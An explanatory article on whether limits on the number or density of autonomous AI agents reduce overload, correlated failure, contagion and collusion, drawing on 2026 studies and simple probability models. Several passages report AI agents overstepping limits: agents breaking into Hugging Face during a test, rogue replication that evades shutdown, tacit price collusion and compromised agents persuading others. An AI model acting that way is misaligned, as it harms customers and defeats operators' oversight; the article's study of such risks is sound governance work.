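# Limits on the number and density of autonomous agents

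## What a cap on agents is and what it is meant to prevent

A cap on autonomous agents is a binding limit on how many may operate at once within a stated boundary, such as a stock market, a website or a city. In the Chinese city of Wuhan, about 100 self-driving taxis stopped at the same time. A cap on the fleet's size would have reduced the number of stopped cars but would not have removed the cause. Exchanges, aviation authorities and cities already limit the numbers or activity of trading algorithms, drones and street robots, and researchers have begun to ask whether AI software agents need similar limits.

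### The terms

An agent is a software system or machine that pursues a goal and takes actions with little human direction. A program that finds and books a hotel is an agent, and so is a delivery robot. Much of the current interest is in agents that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, describes how the model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser, observes the outcome and starts again.

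An instance is one running copy of an agent. If a shop starts 40 copies of the same customer-service agent, it has 40 instances, and Reid and colleagues treat each as a separate agent because each has its own context and behaves separately. Copies are cheap because a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Deciding what counts as one agent can still be hard, since agents can split, merge or exist for only 20 milliseconds, as Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) note.

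An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A courier company runs delivery robots on 50 kilometres of a town's pavement. The company is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys agents and is responsible for them. A council rule that allows at most 200 robots out at any moment is a cap. Density is the number of agents divided by the amount of the resource they share, so 200 robots on 50 kilometres of pavement is four per kilometre. A rate limit restricts actions per unit of time, however many agents take them. For example, the council might allow 30 robot crossings an hour at a busy junction. A share limit restricts the fraction of agents that may depend on one model, vendor or service, such as a rule that no more than half the robots may run the same navigation software.

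These measures can vary independently. If the town doubles its pavement, the density halves but the cap stays the same. A fleet of 50 busy robots can exceed the crossing limit even when a fleet of 200 idle ones would stay within it.

### Three harms

People who want fewer agents usually want to prevent one of three harms, and reducing the number of agents would not necessarily reduce all three.

Overload occurs when agents' demand exceeds the capacity of something they share. Reid and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose agents draw on one pool of credits, refilled daily, for an outside software service. Each agent finishes its own task sooner by using the service freely, so together they empty the pool early and every task stalls, including those of agents that used very little. If N agents each make r requests a second and a server can handle C, overload begins when N ×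 r exceeds C. A cap lowers N but does not limit r. With a capacity of 10,000 requests a second, the server can handle 1,000 agents making 8 requests each. If their operators respond to the cap by doubling each agent's request rate, the same 1,000 agents send 16,000 requests a second and overload the server.

Correlated failure means many agents failing together, and it has two forms. In a common shock, a fault in something the agents share hits many of them directly. Reid and colleagues stress that when an operator starts many instances from one specification, any flaw repeats identically across all of them, unlike in a workforce of people who think independently. If 600 of 1,000 agents run on one model, a bad update that stops the model stops all 600. Under a cap of 500 agents with the same mix of models, it stops 300. How much this helps depends on what the agents were doing. Three hundred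 stalled cars block fewer streets than 600, but a booking service that relies on the agents loses three-fifths of its capacity either way.

The other form is contagion, in which a fault spreads from one agent to the next. The number of agents could matter more here. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so halving the population from 1,000 to 500 cuts the possible links through which a fault could spread from 499,500 to 124,750, or by about three-quarters. This holds only if any agent can reach any other. If each agent deals with the same ten partners before and after the cap, a fault can spread nearly as easily as before.

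Collusion is coordination between agents, with or without an agreement, that harms others, such as by keeping prices above the competitive level. Reid and colleagues describe sales agents that watch one another's prices and learn that rivals match every cut and often follow every rise. Prices can then settle well above the competitive level without the agents exchanging any messages. A cap on agents may make this easier, because two sellers can readily watch and match each other, while one of twenty is more likely to undercut the rest. Ownership also matters, because fifty agents that belong to one seller are still one competitor. Operators have little reason to restrain themselves, since collusion usually profits them at their customers' expense.

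The harms can also reinforce one another. Reid and colleagues imagine an energy market in which many households let shopping agents choose their supplier. One supplier trims its price, and all the agents switch to it at once. It raises its price to cope with the surge, and they all leave for the next cheapest supplier. The agents move together because they react alike, and the number of agents determines how large each surge is.

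### Where someone can count them

Counting agents requires a boundary, which could be a platform, a market or a public space. A platform is the simplest case because one company runs the website, app or social network, sees every account and can refuse entry. A market may span several platforms. A trading agent that quotes the same share on three exchanges is counted three times if each exchange keeps its own count, but once if a regulator counts across the whole market. In a public space, such as a road network or a stretch of airspace, the agents are physical machines sharing physical capacity. A city or an aviation authority can usually see them, whoever owns them.

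The boundary also determines who could enforce a cap. Reid and colleagues sort settings by how much common governance the agents have. A single organisation may govern all of them, several organisations may accept shared rules, or there may be no central authority, as on much of the open internet. Within one organisation, a manager can set the number. Where several organisations share a setting, voluntary restraint does not last, because operators whose agents hold back soon lose out to the others, so whoever runs the setting has to impose the limit. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to turn away those above a cap. A cap on one platform may also just move agents to another, which helps the first platform but not the market that both belong to.

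### Who has asked for a limit

Much of this discussion uses vocabulary from Hammond and colleagues, who sort failures by what the agents want and what people want from the system. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where people don't want it, as in a market. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that arise only in the group) and multi-agent security. Correlated failure belongs under network effects, which include homogeneity among agents. Overload has no separate category, but the closest is the social dilemma, a kind of conflict in which each agent's sensible choice leaves everyone worse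 off.

The number of agents is not one of the paper's seven factors, but it enters the argument in two places. The paper observes that many social processes work only because there are physical limits on how many humans there are and what they can do. A complaints office, for example, may cope only because few people find the time to complain. The paper also raises the concern that whoever has more agents could out-negotiate or exploit those who have fewer. It says that restrictions on deploying some multi-agent systems "could be a useful regulatory tool", but leaves open what the restrictions should contain and where they would be feasible. Its examples of restrictions are mostly rules about conduct, such as automatic pauses in financial trading and a human power to stop autonomous weapons. It adds that open-source agents are hard to curtail after release and that multi-agent systems cross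 borders.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published that taxonomy, returned to the subject with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Their workshop in Paris brought together 40 experts, and it led to a memo titled *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announcement, of 2 September 2026, lists five areas for action:

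- identify agents, through standard IDs and registries of models;
- evaluate how they behave when they meet other systems;
- monitor them continuously, with automated containment;
- report incidents before they spread;
- encourage responsible behaviour through liability, insurance and procurement standards.

None of the five is a ceiling on numbers, although the memo's title includes the word "thresholds". Hadfield and colleagues, writing after a separate workshop in August 2026, ask for similar groundwork: IDs that tie each agent to a legally responsible person, and regular public reports by AI companies on how their models behave in use. None of these measures is a cap, but a cap would need most of them, because a regulator must be able to identify agents to limit their number.

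Two other proposals come closer to a limit on numbers. Reid and colleagues list "population caps" among the ways an organisation could contain rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. They mean a limit that a company places on its own agents, alongside limits on spending, and they make no policy recommendations. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that a large group of agents could together reach general intelligence (the ability to do any task that people routinely do) even if no single member has it. The group's abilities may grow with its population and with the density of its interactions, meaning how much agents deal with one another rather than how many share a road or a server. The paper proposes a trigger rather than a fixed ceiling. For example, if an agent creates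 new agents too quickly, the system quarantines it and restricts its resources. The proposal concerns a future network of agents, and the link between population and ability is a conjecture.

Calls for action increased in September 2026, after agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Carmi Levy, who warns that agents exceed their safety limits and do things nobody can explain. Levy considers the effects so far fairly benign but expects worse once people with bad intentions use the technology. The French version, *«Essaims d’IA»* (Wright, 2026), reports Levy's complaint that the industry has made up the rules as it went along, and the researcher Shion Guha's plea for reasonable regulation. Both ask for oversight of what agents do.

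In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the management scholar Tom Davenport (2026) wants lawmakers to outlaw large swarms. He argues that agents need a human to check them, and that a human can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". In the terms used above, this is an argument from overload, with human attention as the shared capacity. Davenport's figure is a judgement with no measurement behind it, and he does not propose it as a legal threshold. A limit per supervisor would also leave the total unlimited, since a thousand supervisors could run nearly ten thousand agents. Not everyone accepts that the monitor must be human. Davenport cites an article in which Google DeepMind researchers expect agents to monitor one another, though they concede that nobody yet knows how.

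As far as this published debate shows, no existing law or pending bill caps the number of AI software agents. The evidence is indirect and could miss a ceiling set in a licence condition or a sector regulator's rulebook. Still, Davenport, who would have good reason to cite such a law, finds "little or no regulation" to prevent swarms. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examine British rules on online content and financial services, data protection law and the European Union's AI Act. They find that these mainly require firms to govern themselves by identifying risks, putting safeguards in place, watching for failures and improving the safeguards. A firm could choose a population limit as one of its safeguards, but the law would not be imposing it. The AI Act sets a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, but it applies to the computing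 power used in training, not the number of copies running. In Canada, Wright reports, the minister for AI points to measures on privacy, online safety, election deepfakes and AI-generated images of sexual abuse, while critics object that the country still has no comprehensive AI law.

### How many agents there are

The available figures count quite different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
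|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 million | Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Reid and colleagues |
| About 10,000 | Agents that OpenAI set to work on one mathematical problem, Navier-Stokes | Davenport |
| About 1,200 | Agents in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in | Davenport |
| More than 50% | Share of internet traffic that does not come from humans | Hadfield and colleagues, citing the network company Cloudflare |
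| Up more than 1,700% | Requests from AI agents | Hadfield and colleagues, citing Cloudflare |

The Moltbook figure of 1.5 million is the largest count of agents themselves, but security researchers could trace those agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. If no one else was involved, a limit of ten agents per person would have cut the population to 170,000 at most. The total also doesn't show how many agents were active at once, which is what a cap restricts.

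The traffic figures are an even less direct measure of the number of agents. Non-human traffic includes every kind of automated program, many of them far too simple to be agents. A rise of 1,700 percent is an eighteenfold increase in requests, which could come from eighteen times as many agents or from the same agents each making eighteen times as many requests. The sources differ even on a single, closely studied incident. Wright has roughly 1,200 agents hacking Hugging Face, whereas Davenport has 1,200 in the test and 700 taking part in the break-in.

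Large swarms are also not yet typical of ordinary business. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that organisations often had several agents but rarely connected them by design, except in coding tools that hand parts of a task to helper agents. A regulator who wanted to set a cap today would need to know how many agents were running at once within a particular boundary, but Hadfield and colleagues judge that the infrastructure to identify and track agents does not yet exist.

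## Checking whether a cap reduces overload

The condition for overload given earlier, N × r > C, assumes that every agent makes requests at a steady rate. Real demand fluctuates, so a resource that can meet average demand can still be overloaded at a peak. A simple model of this divides time into rounds. In each round, N agents separately decide whether to request one unit of a resource that can supply C units, and overload occurs when more than C agents request one. The capacity-to-population ratio, C/N, is the capacity available per agent. If seven electric cars share two charging points, the ratio is 2/7, or about 0.29. A cap lowers N, which raises the ratio.

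The model comes from a problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994). Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them go. They cannot confer, and they know only the attendance in past weeks. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes. In Arthur's simulations, each person had several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating from week to week, but its average always settled at 60.

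### Seven agents or five

Suppose that each agent makes a request with probability p, whatever the others do. The number of requests, A, then follows a binomial distribution. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, write the chance of overload as one minus the chance that demand fits:

P(A > C) = 1 − Σ [N! / (a!(N − a)!)] × p^a × (1 − p)^(N − a), summed from a = 0 to a = C

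With a capacity of 2 and a request probability of 2/7, the chances that seven agents make zero, one or two requests in a round are 9.5%, 26.6% and 31.9%. These add up to 68%, so overload occurs in the other 32% of rounds. Removing two agents while keeping the same request probability reduces this to about 14%, less than half the original rate.

The effect is sharper in large populations because independent fluctuations partly cancel out. If 700 agents share a capacity of 200 and each asks with probability 2/7 per round, demand exceeds capacity in nearly half of all rounds. With 500 agents, average demand is 143 and capacity is 5.7 standard deviations above it, so overload almost never happens.

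### When the remaining agents ask more often

These gains depend on p staying the same. If the five remaining agents find the resource free more often and raise their request probability to 2/5, average demand goes back up to two and overload goes back up to 32%.

Game theory gives a reason to expect some response of this kind. *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) studies games in which the payoff from entering a market falls as more players enter. A player who stays out receives a fixed amount v, and a player who enters receives v + r(C − m), where m is the number of entrants and r is a positive constant. Entering and staying out are equally attractive when a player who enters expects C entrants in total. If each of the other N − 1 players enters with probability p, then 1 + (N − 1)p = C, so p = (C − 1)/(N − 1). When all N players enter with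 this probability, the expected number of entrants lies between C − 1 and C, however large N is. In the example, the formula gives a request probability of 1/6 for seven agents and 1/4 for five.

| Agents | Request probability | Average demand | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2/7 | 2.00 | 32% |
| 5 | 2/7 (unchanged) | 1.43 | 14% |
| 5 | 2/5 (raised to fill the gap) | 2.00 | 32% |
| 7 | 1/6 (equilibrium) | 1.17 | 10% |
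| 5 | 1/4 (equilibrium) | 1.25 | 10% |

At equilibrium, the cap achieves nothing. Duffy and Hopkins report that in experiments with people, the average number of entrants roughly matches the equilibrium prediction, even though individual behaviour does not. Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026), in *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*, show mathematically that players who repeat what has worked before also bring average entry close to capacity, at least within certain limits on the model's parameters. *Shedding light on El Farol* obtains a similar result with agents that act as simple automata, so sophisticated reasoning is not necessary.

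All of this applies to agents that notice crowding and gain by using spare capacity. A program that backs up files once a night would not begin running twice a night because other programs had left. A cap therefore works best on agents whose task fixes their demand, and worst on agents that constantly look for spare capacity.

### When agents ask at the same time

Agents that run on the same model and see the same information may also make the same choice. Mori and Johnson show how this widens the swings in demand. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the variance of total demand is Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. For the 500 agents above, a correlation of just 0.05 multiplies the variance by 26. Capacity is then only 1.1 standard deviations above average demand, instead of 5.7, so the cap provides much less protection against overload.

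Correlation does not always make overload more likely, although Mori and Johnson conclude that it does. Suppose that the seven agents in the small example always act as one. They all ask in 2/7 of rounds, so overload occurs 29% of the time, slightly less often than when they act independently. But each overload is much worse, because seven requests arrive for two units. Average excess demand per round roughly triples, from 0.46 to 1.43 units. A cap of five would make each overload smaller but leave the frequency at 29%.

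Language models can herd in this way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a GPT model choose repeatedly between two identical roads. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded, the average journey took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of the agents chose the other one and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved over an hour by switching alone. Groups of 20 agents herded just as badly, while groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. Two other model families shifted in the same direction without settling on one road.

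Showing agents more about one another can make this worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran an El Farol game with ten copies of one small open model. The more the agents saw of one another's past choices, the more they tended to go or stay away together, and the lower their joint payoff.

### Seven small models

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) examined the ratio of agents to capacity directly. Seven agents competed for a capacity of 1 to 6. They ran six small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters: GPT-2 (shared by two agents), GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models and two OPT models. In each round, an agent's model received recent demand as a string of digits and predicted the next digit. Software outside the model turned the prediction into q, the probability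 that demand would fit within capacity.

Each agent also had a disposition, d, between 0 and 1, and made a request with probability dq + (1 − d)(1 − q). An agent with d = 1 followed the forecast, usually making a request when the model predicted spare capacity, and an agent with d = 0 did the opposite. An agent that made a request gained a point if demand fitted within capacity and lost one otherwise. These scores were reversed for an agent that made no request. The agents did not have the values of C or N.

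Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Disposition | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical, equivalent to flipping a coin with probability C/N | Fixed | None |
| 2 | Identical | Adapts to results | None |
| 3 | Different | Fixed | None |
| 4 | Different | Adapts to results | None |
| 5 | Different | Adapts to results | Agents join others with similar dispositions |

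Johnson calculated the first two levels mathematically and simulated the other three, using 20 random seeds and 500 rounds per seed at each capacity. The five overload curves cross near C/N = 0.5, and checks with 11 and 15 agents supported this. Below the crossover, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least and the identical learners most. At a capacity of 1, the agents with groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Above a C/N of about 0.6, the two populations that combined different models with learning had almost no overload.

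The number of agents that ask at once explains these overload rates. Identical agents that learn from the same results can gradually come to act as a single group of up to seven, which is too large for any capacity in the experiment. At level 5, agents that differ from one another usually split into three that follow the forecast, three that oppose it and one on its own. The followers ask when the models predict room and the opponents ask when the models predict a crowd, so about three or four requests arrive either way. That is too many for a capacity of 1 or 2 but fits within a capacity of 4 or more. By contrast, the coin-flippers' demand rises with capacity, so they overload a capacity of 2 in 32% of rounds and a capacity of 5 in 36%.

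Groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce because they limited how many agents could move together. With 15 agents, adding groups cut overload by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40. At a ratio of 0.67, adding groups raised overload by 8.9 points, and a more even spread of requests would have used the capacity better.

The figure of 0.5 probably results largely from the design. The seven starting dispositions are evenly spaced and add up to 3.5, so if the models make the same forecast, expected demand starts at 3.5, or half the population, whatever that forecast is. A capacity below half the population will usually be too small. The crossover would be much lower for agents that needed the resource only once a day. The coin-flippers also had an advantage, because their request probability was calculated from C and N, which the other agents did not have.

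The models are tiny and years old, and they never reason about whether to ask. Johnson answers that phones, cars and medical devices without a reliable connection will run small models in groups of about 3 to 15. This is a better defense of the models' size than of their age. Johnson also imposed the grouping rule on the agents, and acknowledges that it is an open question whether they would form such groups by themselves.

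Johnson advises a city with seven electric vehicles to use identical, cheap software if it has two charging stations, and to invest in different models that learn if it has five. Capping the fleet would also change the ratio of stations to vehicles. With two stations, allowing three vehicles instead of seven would raise it from 0.29 to 0.67. But Johnson did not test a cap on an existing population, and three vehicles might behave differently from seven.

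### Larger models

Mori and Johnson put larger models in a similar game and told them the number of agents (N) and the capacity (C). With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies did so in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random with probability C/N would have done so in 31.25%.

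This is weak evidence that more capable models are worse, because the 43 runs also differed in the agents' personality instructions and in how much randomness the researchers added. The groups had only three or four members, and newer models have replaced those tested.

How often the agents caused overload depended on their personality instructions. With three agents and a capacity of 1, groups of cautious agents caused overload in 25% of rounds, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. An operator could therefore undo the effect of a cap, or make one unnecessary, by rewriting its agents' instructions.

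### Too few users

A cap can also leave capacity idle. In the first example, reducing seven agents to five cuts overload from 32% to 14%, but it also lowers average demand. If an overloaded resource still serves two agents and turns the rest away, the average number served drops from 1.54 to 1.26 per round. If overload stops the resource from serving anyone, the average rises slightly, from 0.90 to 0.97. A cap is therefore easier to justify for a system that collapses under excess demand than for one that can turn the excess away.

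Existing agents may not use the available capacity well either. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A had recovered from a failure and could process six jobs a round, but a delayed status report still showed it as unavailable. Server B could process two jobs a round throughout. In the main test, nine jobs and one round remained, and the researchers showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. The agents could have completed eight jobs by sending, for example, seven to A and two to B.

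None of the five models, all released in 2026, managed this. The two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs, leaving B idle. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs. Nine agents choosing independently, each with a 74% chance of picking A, would have averaged 7.4 jobs.

A cap of six agents would have prevented missed deadlines without increasing the number of jobs completed. When Ezaki and colleagues left only six jobs pending, the two models they tested completed all six, the same number as when nine agents crowded onto resource A. Giving each of nine agents a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, worked better for some models. Completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.25 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving all nine agents the same number did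 not produce a comparable gain, and two other models barely responded even to different numbers. Where agents crowd one resource and neglect another, spreading them out can use capacity that a cap would leave idle.

### Measuring capacity per agent

Before choosing a cap, a designer should measure C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, and compare it with how often each agent makes a request. Average demand equals capacity when each agent makes requests at a rate of C/N, so agents need to stay some way below that rate. The designer should measure capacity over the shortest period in which overload does damage, since a server that can handle a day's requests may still fail in a busy second. Engineers can find a server's limit with a load test, but estimating the capacity of a stretch of airspace takes more judgement.

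The next step is to run the system with two different numbers of agents and record each agent's requests. In the example with two units of capacity, the cap is working if each agent's request rate stays near 0.29 when seven agents become five. If the rate climbs to 0.40, the cap has achieved almost nothing, and a rate limit would address the problem more directly. Timing also matters, because agents that all make requests in the same second can overload a resource that is idle for the rest of the minute. If C/N is already 1 or more and no agent can take more than one unit at a time, overload cannot occur, and a cap would only keep users out.

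## Checking whether a cap reduces correlated failure

In a correlated failure, many agents stop working or go wrong at once, unlike in an overload, where the server recovers once demand falls. If a common shock causes the failure, a cap reduces the number of agents that fail but hardly changes the fraction. If the failure spreads from agent to agent by contagion, a cap can stop the spread entirely, provided that agents make fewer contacts when fewer agents are present.

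### Common shocks

Suppose that each of n agents fails on a given day with probability p, and that the failures of any two agents have correlation r. (Both letters had other meanings in the earlier sections.) At r = 0 the agents fail independently, and at r = 1 they always fail together. On average, a fraction p of the fleet fails each day. The variance of that fraction is

p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/n]

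The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as the fleet grows, because independent failures average out. The term r does not depend on n, so changing the fleet's size does not affect it. The table gives the results for a failure probability of 0.01.

| Agents | Standard deviation of the failing fraction, r = 0 | The same, r = 0.2 | Standard deviation of the number failing, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 0.5 |
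| 100 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 45 |

A cap that cuts the fleet from 1,000 agents to 100 makes the swings in the number of failures ten times smaller, but the swings in the fraction of agents that fail stay at about 4.5%.

A standard deviation can understate the severity of correlated failure. These values could arise, for example, if a bad update stops every agent on about one day in 500, and each agent fails independently with a probability of 0.8% on all other days. About 8 of 1,000 agents would fail on an ordinary day, but all 1,000 would fail on the day of the bad update. A cap of 100 would reduce that day's failures to 100. This helps if each stopped agent does separate harm, as when robotaxis blocked streets in Wuhan and San Francisco. It doesn't help if the 100 remaining agents have taken over the work of the other 900, because each failed agent then leaves ten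 times as much work undone.

A cap could also raise r. If small operators with unusual software leave and one large operator takes every place, the remaining agents will have more in common. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation rises to 6.3%, higher than for the uncapped fleet of 1,000. Dividing the fleet evenly between two models with unrelated faults halves the average correlation between agents and reduces the standard deviation from 4.5% to 3.2% without removing any agents.

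### Contagion

Whether a fault spreads depends on R, the average number of further failures each failure causes. R equals the number of other agents each agent contacts multiplied by the probability that a contact passes on the fault. The fault dies out if R is below 1, because each round of failures is smaller than the last. If R is above 1, failures can multiply until there are few new agents left for the fault to reach.

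Suppose that each agent contacts 0.5% of the others and that each contact transmits a fault with probability 0.25. With n agents, R, the average number of failures that each failure directly causes, is about 0.005 × n × 0.25, which reaches 1 at 800 agents. Under a cap of 700, R is 0.875. One initial failure then leads to at most 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) failures on average, which is eight including the first.

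With 1,000 agents, R is 1.25. Many faults still die out early by chance, but a large outbreak is now possible. If contacts are random, the fraction S of the fleet that it reaches is the positive solution of

S = 1 − e^(−RS)

Here e^(−RS) is the probability that none of an agent's contacts in the outbreak passes the fault to it. For R = 1.25, S is about 37%.

All of this depends on each agent's contacts growing with the population. If each agent contacts ten others on average regardless of fleet size, R is always 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.

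| Agents | R if each contacts 0.5% of the others | Reach of a large outbreak | R if each contacts ten others | Reach of a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.88 | None occurs | 2.5 | 89% |
| 800 | 1.00 | Threshold | 2.5 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 37% | 2.5 | 89% |
| 1,600 | 2.00 | 80% | 2.5 | 89% |

If each agent has ten contacts, a cap of 700 still leaves about 625 agents exposed to one outbreak. Many real agents are probably closer to this case, because an agent with time for ten conversations an hour will have ten whether the market holds 700 agents or 7,000. On a shared message board, where every agent reads a sample of what all the others post, contacts are more likely to grow with the population.

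A cap that works still needs a margin below the threshold. If the fault passes on with probability 0.30 instead of 0.25, the threshold drops to 667 agents and a cap of 700 is too high. The threshold also drops to 667 if operators respond to the cap by letting each agent contact 0.6% of the others.

Separating agents can limit the spread of a fault as much as removing them. If an operator splits 1,000 agents into two groups of 500 that never interact, and each agent still contacts 0.5% of those it can reach, R drops from 1.25 to 0.63. The fault then dies out, even though the operator hasn't removed any agents.

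### The case for limiting shared dependence

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse both mechanisms in fleets of agents that run on one foundation model, a general-purpose model on which developers build many products. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the views are their own. They describe the work as preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative, not calibrated to real deployments.

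They measure risk by expected shortfall, here the average harm in the worst 5% of episodes. In their example, each agent's own faults cause 0.15 units of harm on average. In 3% of episodes, a common shock adds one unit of harm to every agent, which raises the average to 0.18 per agent. In a large fleet, the worst 5% of episodes include every shock, so three-fifths of them are shocks, and expected shortfall is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 per agent. In simulations with up to 2,048 agents, it settled at 0.752. Adding more agents cannot bring it below 0.75, whereas without the common shock it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

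Removing agents does not lower the floor either. But the floor is on harm per agent, so the total harm from 1,000 agents is still about ten times that from 100. Nagaraj and Lee's result is therefore compatible with using a cap to limit total damage, but it contradicts the idea that a smaller fleet makes each agent safer.

For contagion, they use the same threshold, R = 1, and add a second route, persuasion between agents that exchange text. A compromised agent sends a request that looks authorised, and the recipient carries it out with its own permissions. If each failure causes 0.8 more through technical connections and 0.4 more through persuasion, R is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. An engineer who had checked only the technical connections would have judged the fleet safe. The two figures can be added only if a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical fault. Otherwise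 R is the larger figure, 0.8, and the fault would die out.

Nagaraj and Lee also show how agents could fail together without sharing a model. They assume that every agent runs on a different model but copies its peers more under stress, as trading programs might in an episode like the flash crash of 2010. When agents pass on 10% of their peers' average harm in normal times and 60% under stress, expected shortfall is 0.29 per agent, compared with average harm of 0.17. The increase under stress is a conjecture. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models herded less than finance professionals had, but it did not put the models under stress. The models followed their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals.

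#### When the fault is an attack

The number of agents matters more when someone causes the shock on purpose. An attack on a single agent yields a fixed gain, v. An attack on the shared model yields a gain of m for each of the K agents that use it, but it costs more and carries a greater risk of punishment. If D is that extra cost, the shared model is the better target when

K > (D + v)/m

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, an attacker who wants money switches to attacking the shared model at 36 agents, and one who wants disruption switches at 5. Hardening the model or making punishment more likely raises the threshold.

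Beyond the threshold, a larger fleet also attracts more effort from attackers. In a second example, the probability of a successful attack in each episode is K/2,000 for a fleet of K agents. The formula gives an expected shortfall per agent of 0.45 for a fleet of 30, 0.75 for 60 and 1.15 for 100 or more. A cap that cut the fleet from 60 to 30 would therefore make each remaining agent safer, which no cap can do against an accidental shock. A cap that cut it from 1,000 to 500 would lower the probability of a successful attack from 50% to 25%, but expected shortfall would stay at 1.15 because attacks would still fill the worst 5% of episodes.

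K is the number of agents that run on the model, wherever they operate. If a town allows only 200 delivery robots but the same model runs in 200,000 machines elsewhere, the town's cap hardly reduces what an attacker stands to gain. A cap would have to apply to all the agents that depend on one model to reduce that gain.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor and that regulators should limit dependence on any single foundation model before trouble starts. They do not propose a ceiling on the number of agents, but they argue that supervisory charges should rise with the number of agents that rely on one model. Adding AI monitors does not solve the problem if they also share a model. The variance of their average error follows the same formula as the variance of the failing fraction, including a part proportional to r that extra monitors cannot remove.

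The floor follows from the assumption that a shock hits the whole fleet, so the practical question is how often such shocks occur. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that there may be only one recorded fleet-wide event, or none, to estimate this from. They also warn that using different models and separating agents may not be enough, because agents can still influence one another.

### How often different models make the same errors

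Limiting dependence on one model helps only to the extent that other models fail at different times. A model monoculture is a population of agents that rely on one model, or on models similar enough to share its flaws. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) explains why adding agents does not make such a population more reliable. If every agent has the same blind spot, an extra agent misses the same errors, and an operator may take their agreement as confirmation.

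The effective number of independent agents is n/[1 + (n − 1)r], where n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their errors. This number cannot exceed 1/r, however many agents there are. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand agents average out their errors no better than five independent ones.

Measured correlations are often higher than 0.2. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, so ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%).

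Using different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors are still correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models judged about 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

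The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another, it was 42% against 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, operators that each choose the best available model will end up with increasingly similar errors.

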